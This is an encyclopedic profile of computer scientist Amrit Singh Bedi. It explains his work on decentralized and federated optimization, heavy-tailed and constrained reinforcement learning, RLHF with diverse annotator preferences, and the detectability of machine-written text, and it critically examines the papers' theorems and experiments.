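# Amrit Singh Bedi: from reinforcement learning theory to aligning language models

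## Training in Kanpur, later appointments and the first research problem

Amrit Singh Bedi is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Central Florida (UCF), where he leads the SafeRR AI Lab. The lab studies how to make language models and other generative systems follow human preferences and safety limits. Bedi trained as an electrical engineer, and his first papers dealt with radio signals, electricity use and groups of machines that learn together. His field is optimization, the mathematics of finding the best choice among many. Much of his work concerns choices that must also satisfy a constraint, such as a limit on cost or a minimum level of safety. Nearly all his papers have several authors, and the first author of the later ones is often a student.

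### Education and appointments

Bedi took a BTech at RBIEBT, an engineering college in Mohali, Punjab, according to IIT Kanpur's *Amrit Singh Bedi*, and then a PhD in electrical engineering at IIT Kanpur under Ketan Rajawat. The earliest entries in *Amrit Singh Bedi*, a page of the computer-science bibliography dblp, date from 2016 and concern radio transmission and scheduling electricity use in a smart grid. Bedi's talk on the PhD thesis, *Distributed and Online Learning with Stochastic Gradient Methods*, won the prize for the best graduation-day talk at the SPCOM 2018 conference in Bangalore, Rajawat's SPiN Lab reported.

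Bedi was a research associate in the US Army Research Laboratory's computational and information sciences directorate from 2019 to 2022, by UCF's dates, and worked there with Alec Koppel and Brian Sadler. He then moved to the University of Maryland, College Park, where sources differ on his title. The university's article *Manocha, Bedi receive Amazon Research Award for 'federated learning'* (December 2022) describes him as a visiting assistant research scientist. An undated Maryland Robotics Center directory entry, *Bedi, Amrit Singh*, lists him as "Postdoc Research Associate". UCF's biography gives the title as "research assistant professor", and Bedi writes "Assistant Research Professor/Scientist". These may have been successive posts or one post under several names.

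Bedi joined UCF in January 2024, with a joint appointment in electrical and computer engineering. He also lists an adjunct assistant professorship at Maryland for 2026 to 2029.

The same few collaborators appear throughout. Koppel was a co-author by 2017, while Bedi was in Kanpur, and remained one after moving to JPMorgan Chase. At Maryland, Bedi worked closely with Dinesh Manocha, Furong Huang and Pratap Tokekar. Bedi's joint papers with Mengdi Wang of Princeton began in 2020, during the Army years, though she is sometimes taken for a Maryland contact. Souradip Chakraborty, first author of many of the later papers, began a Maryland PhD in autumn 2021 with Huang and Manocha as advisers and Koppel as mentor, according to *Resume Souradip Chakraborty*.

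According to UCF's biography, Bedi was also a best-paper finalist at the 2017 Asilomar signal-processing conference, received an honorable mention from the journal *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2020 and won an Amazon Research Award in 2022. His own list adds a seed grant from the defence company Northrop Grumman and two grants from the Army Research Laboratory. He was principal investigator on one, for reinforcement learning in teams of combat vehicles, and co-principal investigator on the other, for risk-sensitive manoeuvres by ground vehicles.

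### Reinforcement learning and human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each step the system observes a state (a robot's position, say), takes an action (turn left), receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it to increase the expected total reward. A constraint usually limits a second running total. For example, a delivery robot might earn a reward for each parcel and incur a cost for each collision. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the expected cost under a limit.

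A language model fits this description too. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next word, and the policy is the model. The reward is hard to define because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's comparisons of answers. The standard method has three steps.

First, developers take a model that can already predict text and train it further on good example answers. They keep a copy of the result as the reference model, π₀.

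Second, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model r, which gives each answer a score, to these choices. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Fitting adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

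Third, developers train the model π by reinforcement learning to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

over prompts x and the model's own answers y. The second term is the KL penalty, after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. It is the average, over the answers that the new model writes, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), so it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable on answers like those it was fitted to. Without it, training tends to drift toward odd text that scores well and reads badly.

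The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the trained model for moving away from the reference model π₀. The best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with scores of 1 and 0. The trained model should give the better answer 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5, and over 99.99% with β = 0.1.

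The second step assumes that each answer has one score, whoever is asking. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, the fitted score for A is about 0.4 higher than the score for B, and the third step then shifts the model toward A for everybody. Bedi and his co-authors addressed this problem in 2024 with a method called MaxMin-RLHF. He had worked on a related problem in Kanpur, with sensors and drones instead of people.

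### Learning without consensus

Suppose a network of machines must learn jointly, with no central computer. Each machine i has its own stream of data, its own loss function fᵢ (a measure of how badly a model fits those data) and its own copy xᵢ of the model. The textbook approach is to minimize the sum of the losses under the consensus constraint xᵢ = xⱼ for every pair of neighbours, so that all the machines end with the same model. This makes much less sense for sensors in different places than for a company that splits one large dataset across many processors to save time.

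Koppel, Sadler and Ribeiro (2016), in *Proximity Without Consensus in Online Multi-Agent Optimization*, made the point bluntly: if the machines' data come from different distributions, consensus yields the wrong solution. They replaced the equality with a limit,

h(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ γᵢⱼ

where h measures how far apart two neighbours' models are (the squared distance, for example) and γᵢⱼ is the tolerance for that pair. A tolerance of zero brings consensus back. Their standard example is a field of sensors measuring a quantity that varies smoothly over space. Neighbouring values are close, so a neighbour's readings carry information, but the values are not equal.

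An example with two sensors shows how the limit can reduce error. Sensor A has a few noisy temperature readings that average 20 degrees, and sensor B has a few that average 26. The true temperatures are 21.5 and 24.5. With squared error as the loss, the network minimizes (a − 20)² + (b − 26)². If the sensors ignore each other, they report 20 and 26, and each is wrong by 1.5 degrees. Under consensus both report 23, and each is still wrong by 1.5. If they can differ by at most 2 degrees, so that (a − b)² ≤ 4, the best estimates are 22 and 24, each wrong by 0.5. These numbers favor the method. Someone has to choose the limit, and a much tighter one would give nearly the same result as consensus, while a much looser one would have no effect.

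To find 22 and 24 without a central computer, Koppel and colleagues used a saddle-point method. It folds the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ, which acts as a price on disagreement:

L = (a − 20)² + (b − 26)² + λ · ((a − b)² − 4)

The sensors then alternate between moving each estimate a small step downhill on L and moving the multiplier a small step uphill. The multiplier rises in proportion to the excess (a − b)² − 4 when the estimates are too far apart and falls when they are closer than they need to be, but never goes below zero. The goal is a saddle point, where L is lowest with respect to the estimates and highest with respect to the multiplier.

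With a step size of 0.01, the method starts at a = 20, b = 26 and λ = 0. In the first round neither estimate moves, because each is already at the minimum of its own loss. The excess is 36 − 4 = 32, so λ rises to 0.32. In the second round the positive λ moves a up to 20.04 and b down to 25.96, and λ rises to 0.64. After ten rounds the estimates are about 21.2 and 24.8. The multiplier λ overshoots, peaking near 2.7 and pulling the estimates closer together than the limit requires, then falls. The estimates settle at 22 and 24 with λ = 1, where the pull of each sensor's own data balances the pull of its neighbour.

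The full algorithm has one multiplier for each constraint and shrinks every multiplier slightly each round to keep past violations from accumulating. Each machine needs to exchange models and multipliers only with its direct neighbours.

All of this assumes a common clock. Real networks mix devices with different processors, power budgets and rates of incoming data, and waiting for the slowest device slows down the whole network. The main contribution of *Beyond Consensus and Synchrony in Online Decentralized Optimization using Saddle Point Method* (Bedi, Koppel and Rajawat, 2017), the work presented at Asilomar, was to remove the need for a common clock. Each machine makes the same two moves using whatever information it has, even if that is several rounds old, provided the delay never exceeds a fixed maximum.

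They also dropped any assumption about where the data come from, so the losses may even be adversarial. Because convergence to a true answer is not a meaningful goal in that setting, they measured regret, which is the total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed decision that respects the limits, chosen with hindsight. They also measured network discrepancy, the total amount by which neighbours exceed their limits. They proved that with a step size of 1/√T, regret grows no faster than √T and network discrepancy no faster than T^(3/4).

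The bound on average regret per round shrinks as 1/√T, so four times as many rounds halve it. The bound on average violation shrinks as 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. The guarantee on agreement therefore tightens much more slowly than the guarantee on accuracy. The discrepancy also allows rounds in which two neighbours are closer than required to offset rounds in which they are too far apart, so the theorem limits disagreement only on average. This is harmless for temperature estimates but would matter if the constraint were a safety limit.

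They tested the method by having camera-carrying drones locate a target on the ground from the angles at which they saw it, with a limit on how far apart two drones' estimates could be. Over 500 rounds, the drones that exchanged information had lower regret than drones that learned alone, and the delayed version did almost as well as the synchronized one. But there was only one target, so the right answer was the same for every drone, and the test did not include the natural comparison with a method that enforced consensus. It therefore supports the claims about delays and the value of sharing more than the claim that differing models beat a single one.

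A companion preprint, *Asynchronous Decentralized Stochastic Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (Bedi, Koppel and Rajawat, 2017), treats data that follow a fixed but unknown distribution. The constraint there can be something other than closeness, such as a minimum signal quality for a phone that faces interference from its neighbours. The experiment is a cellular network that manages this interference through adjustable prices. Both lines of work became journal articles in 2019.

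### FedBC and the Amazon award

Five years later Bedi returned to the idea in federated learning, a setting of far more practical interest. A server sends a model to many phones or other devices, each device improves it on its own data, and the server averages the results into a new shared model. The raw data never leave the device. The standard algorithm, FedAvg, aims to train one model for all devices. *FedBC* (Bedi, Fan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. A single shared model may miss how a particular person writes, but one person's messages are too few to train a good model.

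FedBC stands for "federated learning beyond consensus". Each device keeps a local model xᵢ, which must stay within a squared distance γᵢ of the global model z on the server. In every round the server sends z to a random selection of devices. Each selected device takes several training steps on its own loss plus a penalty λᵢ · ‖xᵢ − z‖², then raises or lowers the multiplier λᵢ depending on whether xᵢ exceeds its distance limit. The server then averages the local models, weighted by their multipliers, to form the new global model. If two devices return multipliers of 3 and 1, the first counts for three quarters of the new model.

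Weighting an average by the amount of data favours the devices with the most data. FedBC instead gives a device more weight when its local model repeatedly exceeds its limit, which often means that the global model works badly for that device. On synthetic data with 30 users, Bedi and colleagues found that after about 100 rounds the global model was nearly as accurate for the user with the least data as for the user with the most. Under FedAvg, the gap between those two users could still reach 100 percentage points after nearly 200 rounds. With one pass over the local data per round, FedBC's overall accuracy on the same task was 87.8%, compared with 83.6% for FedAvg. Its lead over q-FedAvg, an existing method designed for fairness, was under one point.

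Manocha and Bedi also received $50,000 from Amazon for a project titled "Ensuring Fairness via Federated Learning Beyond Consensus". The University of Maryland describes the money as unrestricted funding.

The paper's main result is on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Bedi and colleagues split the photographs among devices in 15 ways, varying how many classes a device typically held and how unevenly the data were spread. FedBC produced the most accurate global model in 12 of them. Its largest lead over the best rival was 4.6 points (55.3% against 50.7%), but in a couple of the 12 the lead was a fraction of a point, well within the variation between runs. They conclude that FedBC has the best global performance against all baselines, which slightly overstates these results.

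The proven results are more modest than the experimental ones. Bedi and colleagues proved that the global model approaches a point where the loss is nearly flat, which need not be the best model. Some error remains however long training runs. Part of it grows with the square of the difference between devices, and large differences are the reason to use such a method. The theorem also takes the limits γᵢ as given, so it does not cover the rule of thumb that adjusts them in the experiments, though the rule seems to work. Each device starts with a limit of zero, and the rule, as Bedi and colleagues note, always tends to raise it. Devices therefore begin close to consensus and gradually get more freedom.

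FedBC's local models were more accurate than those of pFedMe, a method built for personalization, in all 15 CIFAR-10 settings, but less accurate than those of another such method, Per-FedAvg, in all 15, sometimes by a wide margin (60% against 86% in one case). One extra step of fine-tuning on each device narrowed the gap in every setting. However, the paper describes this step as tuning on the test data, which would inflate the score if meant literally. A better solution was to combine FedBC with Per-FedAvg's training technique, which prepares a model to adapt quickly to new data. The combination had higher local accuracy than Per-FedAvg in 10 of the 15 settings.

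## Reinforcement learning theory at the Army laboratory and Maryland

At the Army laboratory, Bedi turned to reinforcement learning, where the policy determines what data the learner sees. For example, a robot that never turns left learns nothing about what lies to the left. This problem recurs in his work on exploration and, later, on human feedback. He published a paper on constraints between the two, which reuses the multipliers from his Kanpur work.

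### Policies that try distant actions

A robot's speed or steering angle varies continuously, and the usual policy draws it from a Gaussian, or bell curve. The current state determines the curve's centre m, and a scale σ sets its width. Training makes actions that led to high reward more likely. The density of an action a falls off as exp(−(a − m)²/2σ²), so the policy almost never samples actions far from m, and training cannot reinforce actions that are never sampled.

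In *On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search* (2021), Bedi, Parayil and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car between two hills. A goal worth 10 points is close to where the car starts, and one worth 500 is on the far side. A Gaussian policy reaches the nearer goal and stays there, because every small change lowers its reward.

They replace the Gaussian with a heavy-tailed distribution, one whose density falls off slowly. Their main example is the Cauchy:

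density of a = 1 / (πσ · (1 + ((a − m)/σ)²))

The Cauchy distribution also has a single central hump, but far from the centre its density falls only as the inverse square of the distance. A draw lands more than five scale units from the centre about 12.6% of the time under the Cauchy and about once in 1.7 million draws under the Gaussian. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because half of Cauchy draws lie within one scale unit of the centre, compared with 68% of Gaussian draws. Widening the Gaussian until half of its draws also lie within one Cauchy unit raises its chance of a draw beyond five of those units to about 1 in 1,300.

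Heavy tails slow training by the usual measure, which is how fast the gradient (the slope of expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters) shrinks toward zero. Bedi and colleagues describe the tails by an index α, which is 2 for the Gaussian, 1 for the Cauchy and lower for heavier tails. A second number, β, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the update direction changes with the parameters. They proved that bringing the average squared gradient down to ζ takes on the order of 1/ζ^(1+1/β) updates, apart from a residual error due to extreme actions. Halving ζ therefore takes four times as many updates when β = 1, which is the standard rate, and eight times as many when β = 0.5. The theorem requires β to be at most α − 1, so the guaranteed rate is slower for heavier tails. At α = 1 no positive β is allowed, so the theorem as stated does not cover the Cauchy, the distribution they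 mainly tested.

A small gradient shows only that training has reached a flat point, which could be the 10-point goal. The paper's more interesting result is how long training stays there. Bedi and colleagues model training as a climb disturbed by random jolts of size ε. In one dimension, if the jolts are Gaussian, the time to leave a peak grows exponentially with the peak's height divided by ε². If they are heavy-tailed, it grows only as (a/ε)^α, where a is the width of the peak. If ε halves and α = 1.5, the heavy-tailed escape takes 2.8 times as long, while a Gaussian escape that took e⁵ (about 150) steps takes e²⁰ (nearly 500 million). Gaussian jolts have to push the search downhill in many small steps, but a heavy-tailed search can leave in one jump, so only the width matters. It therefore leaves narrow peaks quickly and spends most of its time on wide ones. A wide peak is not necessarily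 a high one, so the theorem does not guarantee that training finds the best policy.

In the car problem, the Cauchy policy reached the large prize and the Gaussian policy reached only the small one. The evidence for the explanation, which assumes that a Gaussian policy produces jolts with α = 2, is weaker. In a second toy problem, Bedi and colleagues estimated α from the updates and got about 0.2 for the Cauchy policy and about 1 for the Gaussian. The Cauchy policy's jolts had heavier tails, but the Gaussian policy's were already heavy-tailed, so the contrast between exponential and polynomial escape times does not describe that test.

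The escape-time proof also assumes a finite number of separate peaks. Large neural networks are unlikely to satisfy this, since many different parameter settings give the same policy. The assumptions as stated in the preprint also contradict each other, because they require expected reward to grow without limit as the parameters grow, yet require rewards to be bounded.

### HTRON: the Cauchy policy on a robot

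Weerakoon, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to the Clearpath Husky, a wheeled outdoor robot, in *HTRON*. They wanted to avoid designing a detailed reward for every situation. The robot earns a distance reward only around the halfway point and at the goal, and loses 100 points for a collision. It also earns a small reward whenever it faces within 45 degrees of the goal, so the scheme is less sparse than they suggest. The policy draws speed and turning rate from a Cauchy distribution, and the method clips both the actions and the updates because extreme draws can destabilize training.

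They trained in a simulator and compared HTRON with other learning methods, of which PPO (a standard algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy) did best. They also ran two classical planners that need no training. DWA steers around obstacles using a flat laser scan, and Ego-graph uses a map of the ground's height. The success rates were:

| Task | HTRON | PPO | DWA | Ego-graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
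| Reaching a goal | 72% | 46% | 100% | 89% |
| Avoiding obstacles | 62% | 38% | 100% | 59% |
| Crossing uneven ground | 72% | 37% | 27% | 66% |

HTRON clearly beat the other learning methods, but its results against the planners were mixed. DWA never failed on the first two tasks, and Ego-graph came close to HTRON's success rate on uneven ground while needing fewer time steps (198 against 244). Weerakoon and colleagues say they aimed for faster learning from sparse rewards, not a competitive navigation system, which fairly describes what they achieved.

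The abstract is less carefully worded, reporting average improvements over the other methods of 34.41% in success rate, 15.15% in time and 24.9% in elevation cost, a measure of how much the robot climbs and descends. Each figure matches a comparison with PPO alone on a single task. The first is the gap in percentage points on uneven ground, and the second comes from the goal-reaching task.

Doubling σ to widen the Gaussian policies made them less stable without making them learn faster. PPO and a related method, TRPO, often failed to converge with the Cauchy distribution. Weerakoon and colleagues also ran HTRON on a real Husky. They show sample routes and report that HTRON could do the tasks it had learned in simulation.

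### Keeping the final policy within the limit

Exploration is risky when some actions do damage. In constrained reinforcement learning, the fast methods available in 2021 guaranteed only that the final policy would violate the constraints by no more than a small amount ε. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) sought to eliminate this violation in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*.

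They first rewrite the problem in terms of μ(s, a), the share of time that the system spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is a complicated function of the policy but a simple weighted sum of these shares. So is safety, if g(s, a) is a score that must average at least zero. The task becomes

maximize Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a) subject to Σ μ(s, a) · g(s, a) ≥ κ

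with a further rule that the time flowing into each state must match the time flowing out. Setting κ = 0 gives the true limit. The policy follows from the shares: in state s, it takes each action in proportion to μ(s, a).

The primal-dual method is the same saddle-point method used for the sensor networks. The shares are the primal variables. The dual variables are multipliers, one for each safety limit and one for the flow rule at each state. In every round, the algorithm draws a state and an action, mostly in proportion to the current shares, and gets the next state from a simulator. It then increases the share of that pair if its reward plus its safety score, weighted by the safety multiplier, is high. It raises the safety multiplier if the safety score is below κ. At the end, it averages the shares over all rounds.

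After T rounds, this average can still miss its target by an amount that shrinks as 1/√T. With κ = 0, that error could make the policy unsafe. Bai and colleagues therefore set κ slightly above zero, enough to cover the possible error. If the error could be 0.05, the target is a safety score of 0.05, so the final policy still scores at least zero.

Aiming higher reduces the reward only slightly. Suppose a known policy has a safety score of 0.5. Mixing 10% of that policy's shares with 90% of the best policy's gives a score of at least 0.05 and loses at most 10% of the best reward. Quadrupling the number of samples halves the error, the necessary κ and this loss. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022) also explains that the loss of reward and the violation shrink at the same rate, so a margin of that size removes the violation without slowing convergence.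 Bedi, Rajawat and Zeeshan Akhtar had already used such margins in ordinary constrained optimization.

The method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the best reward with no violation, compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier method. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many samples instead of 32. The sample count also grows with the number of states multiplied by the number of actions.

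The theorem guarantees "zero violation" only in the sense that the final policy's expected safety score, averaged over possible training runs, is at least zero. An unlucky run could still produce a policy that breaks the limit, and a policy that respects the limit on average can still break it on some occasions. The theorem also allows violations during training, but these need not happen in the real world because the method assumes a simulator that can start from any state.

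The test used a small queue with room for five customers, which gives six states, and 16 combinations of service and arrival rates. Averaged over 200 runs with the margin, the safety scores stayed above zero and the reward was about the same as without it.

The theorem does not cover large neural networks. It requires a finite table with an entry for every state and action. If the state is the text so far, a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10⁴⁷ possible states after ten words. A network avoids the table by computing the policy from shared parameters, but the problem is then no longer linear in what is being trained, and the proof depends on that linearity. The method also requires that some policy satisfy the limits with a margin, and it uses the size of that margin to cap the multipliers.

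### PARL: when the reward shapes its own evidence

In robotics, researchers run RLHF as a loop. The robot learns a policy for the current reward model, people compare short clips of its behaviour, and developers refit the reward model to those comparisons and start again. The clips therefore depend on the reward model. In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual refitting step ignores this dependence and so optimizes the wrong objective.

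They write the loop as a two-level problem. Let ν stand for the parameters of the reward model and θ for those of the policy:

- lower level: θ*(ν) is the policy that earns the highest expected total reward under the reward model ν
- upper level: choose ν to maximize G(ν), the average of log P_ν(the clip people chose) over pairs of clips produced by the policy θ*(ν)

P_ν is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the total reward of each clip. Changing ν affects G in two ways. It changes the probability that the model assigns to people's choices on the existing clips, and it changes the policy, which in turn changes the clips. The usual pipeline uses a fixed dataset of clips, so it ignores the second effect. A government makes a similar mistake if it predicts the revenue from a higher income tax using last year's working hours. Tax design is one of the paper's examples of a two-level problem,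 with households at the lower level and the government at the upper.

The dropped term can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the robot's behaviour produces two kinds of comparison, A and B, equally often, and the average log-probability of people's choices is −0.7 on A and −0.3 on B. Raising ν improves the fit on A at a rate of 0.2 and worsens it on B at a rate of 0.1. On fixed data the slope is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the usual pipeline raises ν. But suppose raising ν also increases the share of A at a rate of 0.4. This adds 0.4 × (−0.7 + 0.3) = −0.16 to the slope, which becomes −0.11, so ν should fall.

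This example also shows a weakness in the objective. The extra term favours B because people's choices there are easier to predict, even though that does not make B better behaviour. The problem disappears if the upper level measures something that matters in itself, such as social welfare or the energy a robot arm uses. According to dblp, the preprint was first titled *Aligning Agent Policy with Externalities*, and the framework arguably suits that purpose better than it suits RLHF.

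The algorithm, A-PARL, repeats these steps:

1. Hold the reward model fixed and improve the policy for K steps, to approximate θ*(ν).
2. Estimate how the best policy would move if ν changed.
3. Combine that estimate with the fit to people's choices to get the full slope of G, and move ν a small step.

The second step uses the fact that the slope of the lower-level objective V with respect to θ is zero at the best policy. It must stay zero as ν changes, which gives

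dθ*/dν = − (∂²V/∂ν∂θ) / (∂²V/∂θ²)

For V = −(θ − 2ν)², where the best θ is 2ν, the formula correctly gives −4/(−2) = 2. With many parameters, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for each policy parameter. For a network with a billion parameters, that matrix has 10¹⁸ entries.

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient of G shrinks as 1/T over T rounds. This guarantees that the method approaches a flat point, though not necessarily the best reward model. They call the result a sample complexity bound, but the proof assumes exact gradients and therefore has no sampling error. The proof also lets the number of policy steps per round, K, grow by one each round, so 100 rounds take 5,050 policy steps. Over N policy steps, the rate is closer to 1/√N.

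The strongest assumption is that the lower level has a single best θ, no false peaks, and an invertible matrix of second derivatives. Chakraborty and colleagues point to simple policies that can meet such conditions. Neural networks generally do not, since swapping two hidden units gives different parameters but the same policy. The car between two hills also breaks the assumption, because its 10-point goal is the kind of false peak that Bedi sought to escape in his earlier paper.

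The experiments simulated a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah" and a robot arm that opens doors and presses buttons. Simulated teachers compared the clips using the true reward, with some deliberate mistakes and short-sightedness added. Chakraborty and colleagues compared A-PARL with PEBBLE, a leading method for learning from preferences, and with a version of PEBBLE that adds SURF, a data-augmentation technique. A-PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples and performed nearly as well as a robot trained directly on the true reward. After 500,000 steps, the arm trained with A-PARL could open the door, but the one trained with PEBBLE got stuck.

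These are good results on a few tasks, averaged over five runs each. The researchers limited how much augmentation SURF could use, and acknowledge that more would have helped it considerably. They also used first-order approximations to keep the computation manageable, so the experiments are stronger evidence for the general idea of accounting for the policy's response than for the exact algorithm in the theorem.

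## First work on language models: detecting machine text and serving people who disagree

In 2023 Bedi joined a dispute at the University of Maryland over whether anyone can reliably detect machine-written text. The next year he worked on training one model for people who want different answers. His work on both problems relies on total variation distance (TV), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no outcome can come from both.

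### How much text a detector needs

In March 2023 Soheil Feizi's group at Maryland argued that detection has a limit. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector satisfies

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

where TV is the distance between human and machine text. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If TV is 0.1, the best possible detector reaches only 0.595. They expected better models to imitate people more closely, which would reduce TV until detection failed. Their evidence included four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, whose estimated distance from human text fell as the models grew.

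Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied in April that a detector often has more than one sample. A suspected bot on Twitter, for example, has usually posted many times. If the samples are independent and share one source, small differences add up. Unless the two distributions are identical, the TV between whole collections approaches 1. For a single-sample TV of δ and a target AUROC of a, they put the number of samples needed on the order of

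(1/δ²) · log(1/(1 − a))

With δ = 0.1 and a target of 0.95, this comes to about 300 sentences, ignoring an unspecified constant. Halving δ raises the number to about 1,200. They present the formula as a minimum, but it is better read as the number that suffices in the hardest case. If a model put a telltale phrase in 10% of its sentences and people never used it, TV would also be 0.1, but 22 sentences would be enough.

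Sentences in one essay are not independent, because they share a topic. A second theorem allows for this and requires more sentences when the dependence is stronger. Neither theorem covers an essay that a person and a model wrote together.

In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. That gain is suspiciously large, because a second independent text would raise 73% only to about 81% if the scores followed bell curves. Something else probably contributed. Paraphrasing the machine text reduced detection performance by about 15%, though longer texts still helped.

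The two theoretical results are compatible. In the University of Maryland's *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?* (2023), Feizi talked about judging a random sentence, while Bedi recommended analysing whole paragraphs or documents. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), Geng and Poibeau suggest that researchers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how people use and edit machine text.

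By late 2026, detectors could often identify machine writing from a single text, provided nobody had disguised it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Out of 9,687 human texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker. Ordinary machine text has therefore remained detectable as models have improved, contrary to what Feizi's group expected, although their theorem still holds.

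Edited text is still difficult to classify. *Watching the detectors* (2026), a University of Florida study, tested five commercial detectors on research papers. Two did well until the researchers asked the language model for more complex vocabulary. False accusations are also a problem. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human-written abstracts that an AI had only lightly edited.

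### How one reward model averages people

PARL, like standard RLHF, fitted a single reward model to everyone's choices. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, February 2024), which Bedi co-authored, examined what this does when groups of people want different things.

Suppose 80% of annotators choose answer A over answer B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% choose A with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is

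0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a score for A about 1.05 higher than B's. Separate fits would put A 2.2 ahead of B for the majority and 2.2 behind for the minority, so the pooled model fits neither group. Reinforcement learning then makes this worse for the minority. If the reference model writes both answers equally often and the KL penalty has β = 0.1, the trained model writes A over 99.99% of the time, even for the people who would choose B nine times out of ten.

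Theorem 1 of the paper puts a lower bound on a group's alignment gap. This gap is the difference between the best model for that group and the single-reward model, measured by the group's own reward minus the KL penalty:

alignment gap ≥ λ · ε · (1 − η) / (64 · β² · L · D²)

The terms are:

- η: the group's share of the feedback
- ε: how unusual its preferences are, which is the TV between its choices and those of a comparison group, minus the largest TV between any other group and that comparison group
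- β: the strength of the KL penalty
- D: an upper limit on the size of the numerical features that describe an answer
- λ: the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, which is near zero if some features are almost redundant
- L: 1/c, where c is the lowest probability that a model may give any answer

In the example, ε is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and 1 − η is also 0.8 for the minority. Their product is 0.64, which is the distance between the pooled probability of 0.74 and the minority's 0.1. For the majority, the product is 0.16. A group therefore fares worse if it is small or if its preferences are unusual.

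The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward that is a weighted sum of bounded features, and one group whose preferences are further out than any other's. It also needs the minimum probability c, which makes the bound very weak for text. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word answers, so c can be at most 10⁻⁴⁷, L is at least 10⁴⁷, and the guaranteed gap is practically zero. The theorem is better evidence for which groups lose out than for how much they lose.

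The proof has also had errors. Chakraborty and colleagues thank Rui Yang and Han Zhao for finding a bug in an earlier proof of Lemma 1, which bounds the error in the reward model. In the published proof of Theorem 1, a later step should square that bound but leaves ε(1 − η) unsquared. Correcting this would change 0.64 in the example to 0.41, and the gap would still be positive.

Bedi and his coauthors call the theorem an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. But no single model can be best for two groups that want opposite answers, even if it is trained with several reward models. MaxMin-RLHF also trains a single model, though it changes which compromise that model makes.

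### The MaxMin algorithm

The method first has to find the groups, since developers often do not know who belongs to which. It uses expectation-maximization, a standard technique that alternates between assigning people to groups and updating the description of each group:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model makes that person's recorded choices most probable.
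3. Refit each reward model to the choices of the annotators now in its group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

Suppose an annotator made three choices. One reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the other gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.504 and 0.06, so the annotator joins the first model's group. This method requires several choices from each person and a record of who made them.

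The second stage trains the language model. In each round, the algorithm computes the current model's average reward for every group and picks the group with the lowest. It then updates the model with PPO to raise that group's reward, subject to the KL penalty. If another group becomes the worst served, the next round trains on that group's reward instead. The objective is

maximize over π: the lowest average reward of any group − β · KL(π, π₀)

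Chakraborty and colleagues take this from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does. Everyone here shares one model, which has to accommodate their disagreement, whereas Bedi's work in Kanpur let neighbouring machines keep different models.

The rule needs rewards that are comparable between groups, but Bradley–Terry scores are not, because adding 5 to all of one group's scores would fit its choices equally well. Such a shift can change the result completely. In the 80/20 example, suppose each group's two scores average zero. A is then worth 1.1 to the majority and −1.1 to the minority, with the signs reversed for B, and the fairest model writes each answer half the time. If B is instead set to zero for both groups, the same choices make A worth 2.2 to the majority and −2.2 to the minority. The minority is then worse off whenever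 the model writes A, so training pushes the model toward B for everyone.

### What the experiments showed

The first test used GPT-2 and the opening words of film reviews. The majority, which gave 80% of the feedback, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. A model trained on one pooled reward wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. This shows that pooling can leave a minority preference unmet even when it is easy to satisfy. However, the test involved little real conflict, because a review can be both short and positive.

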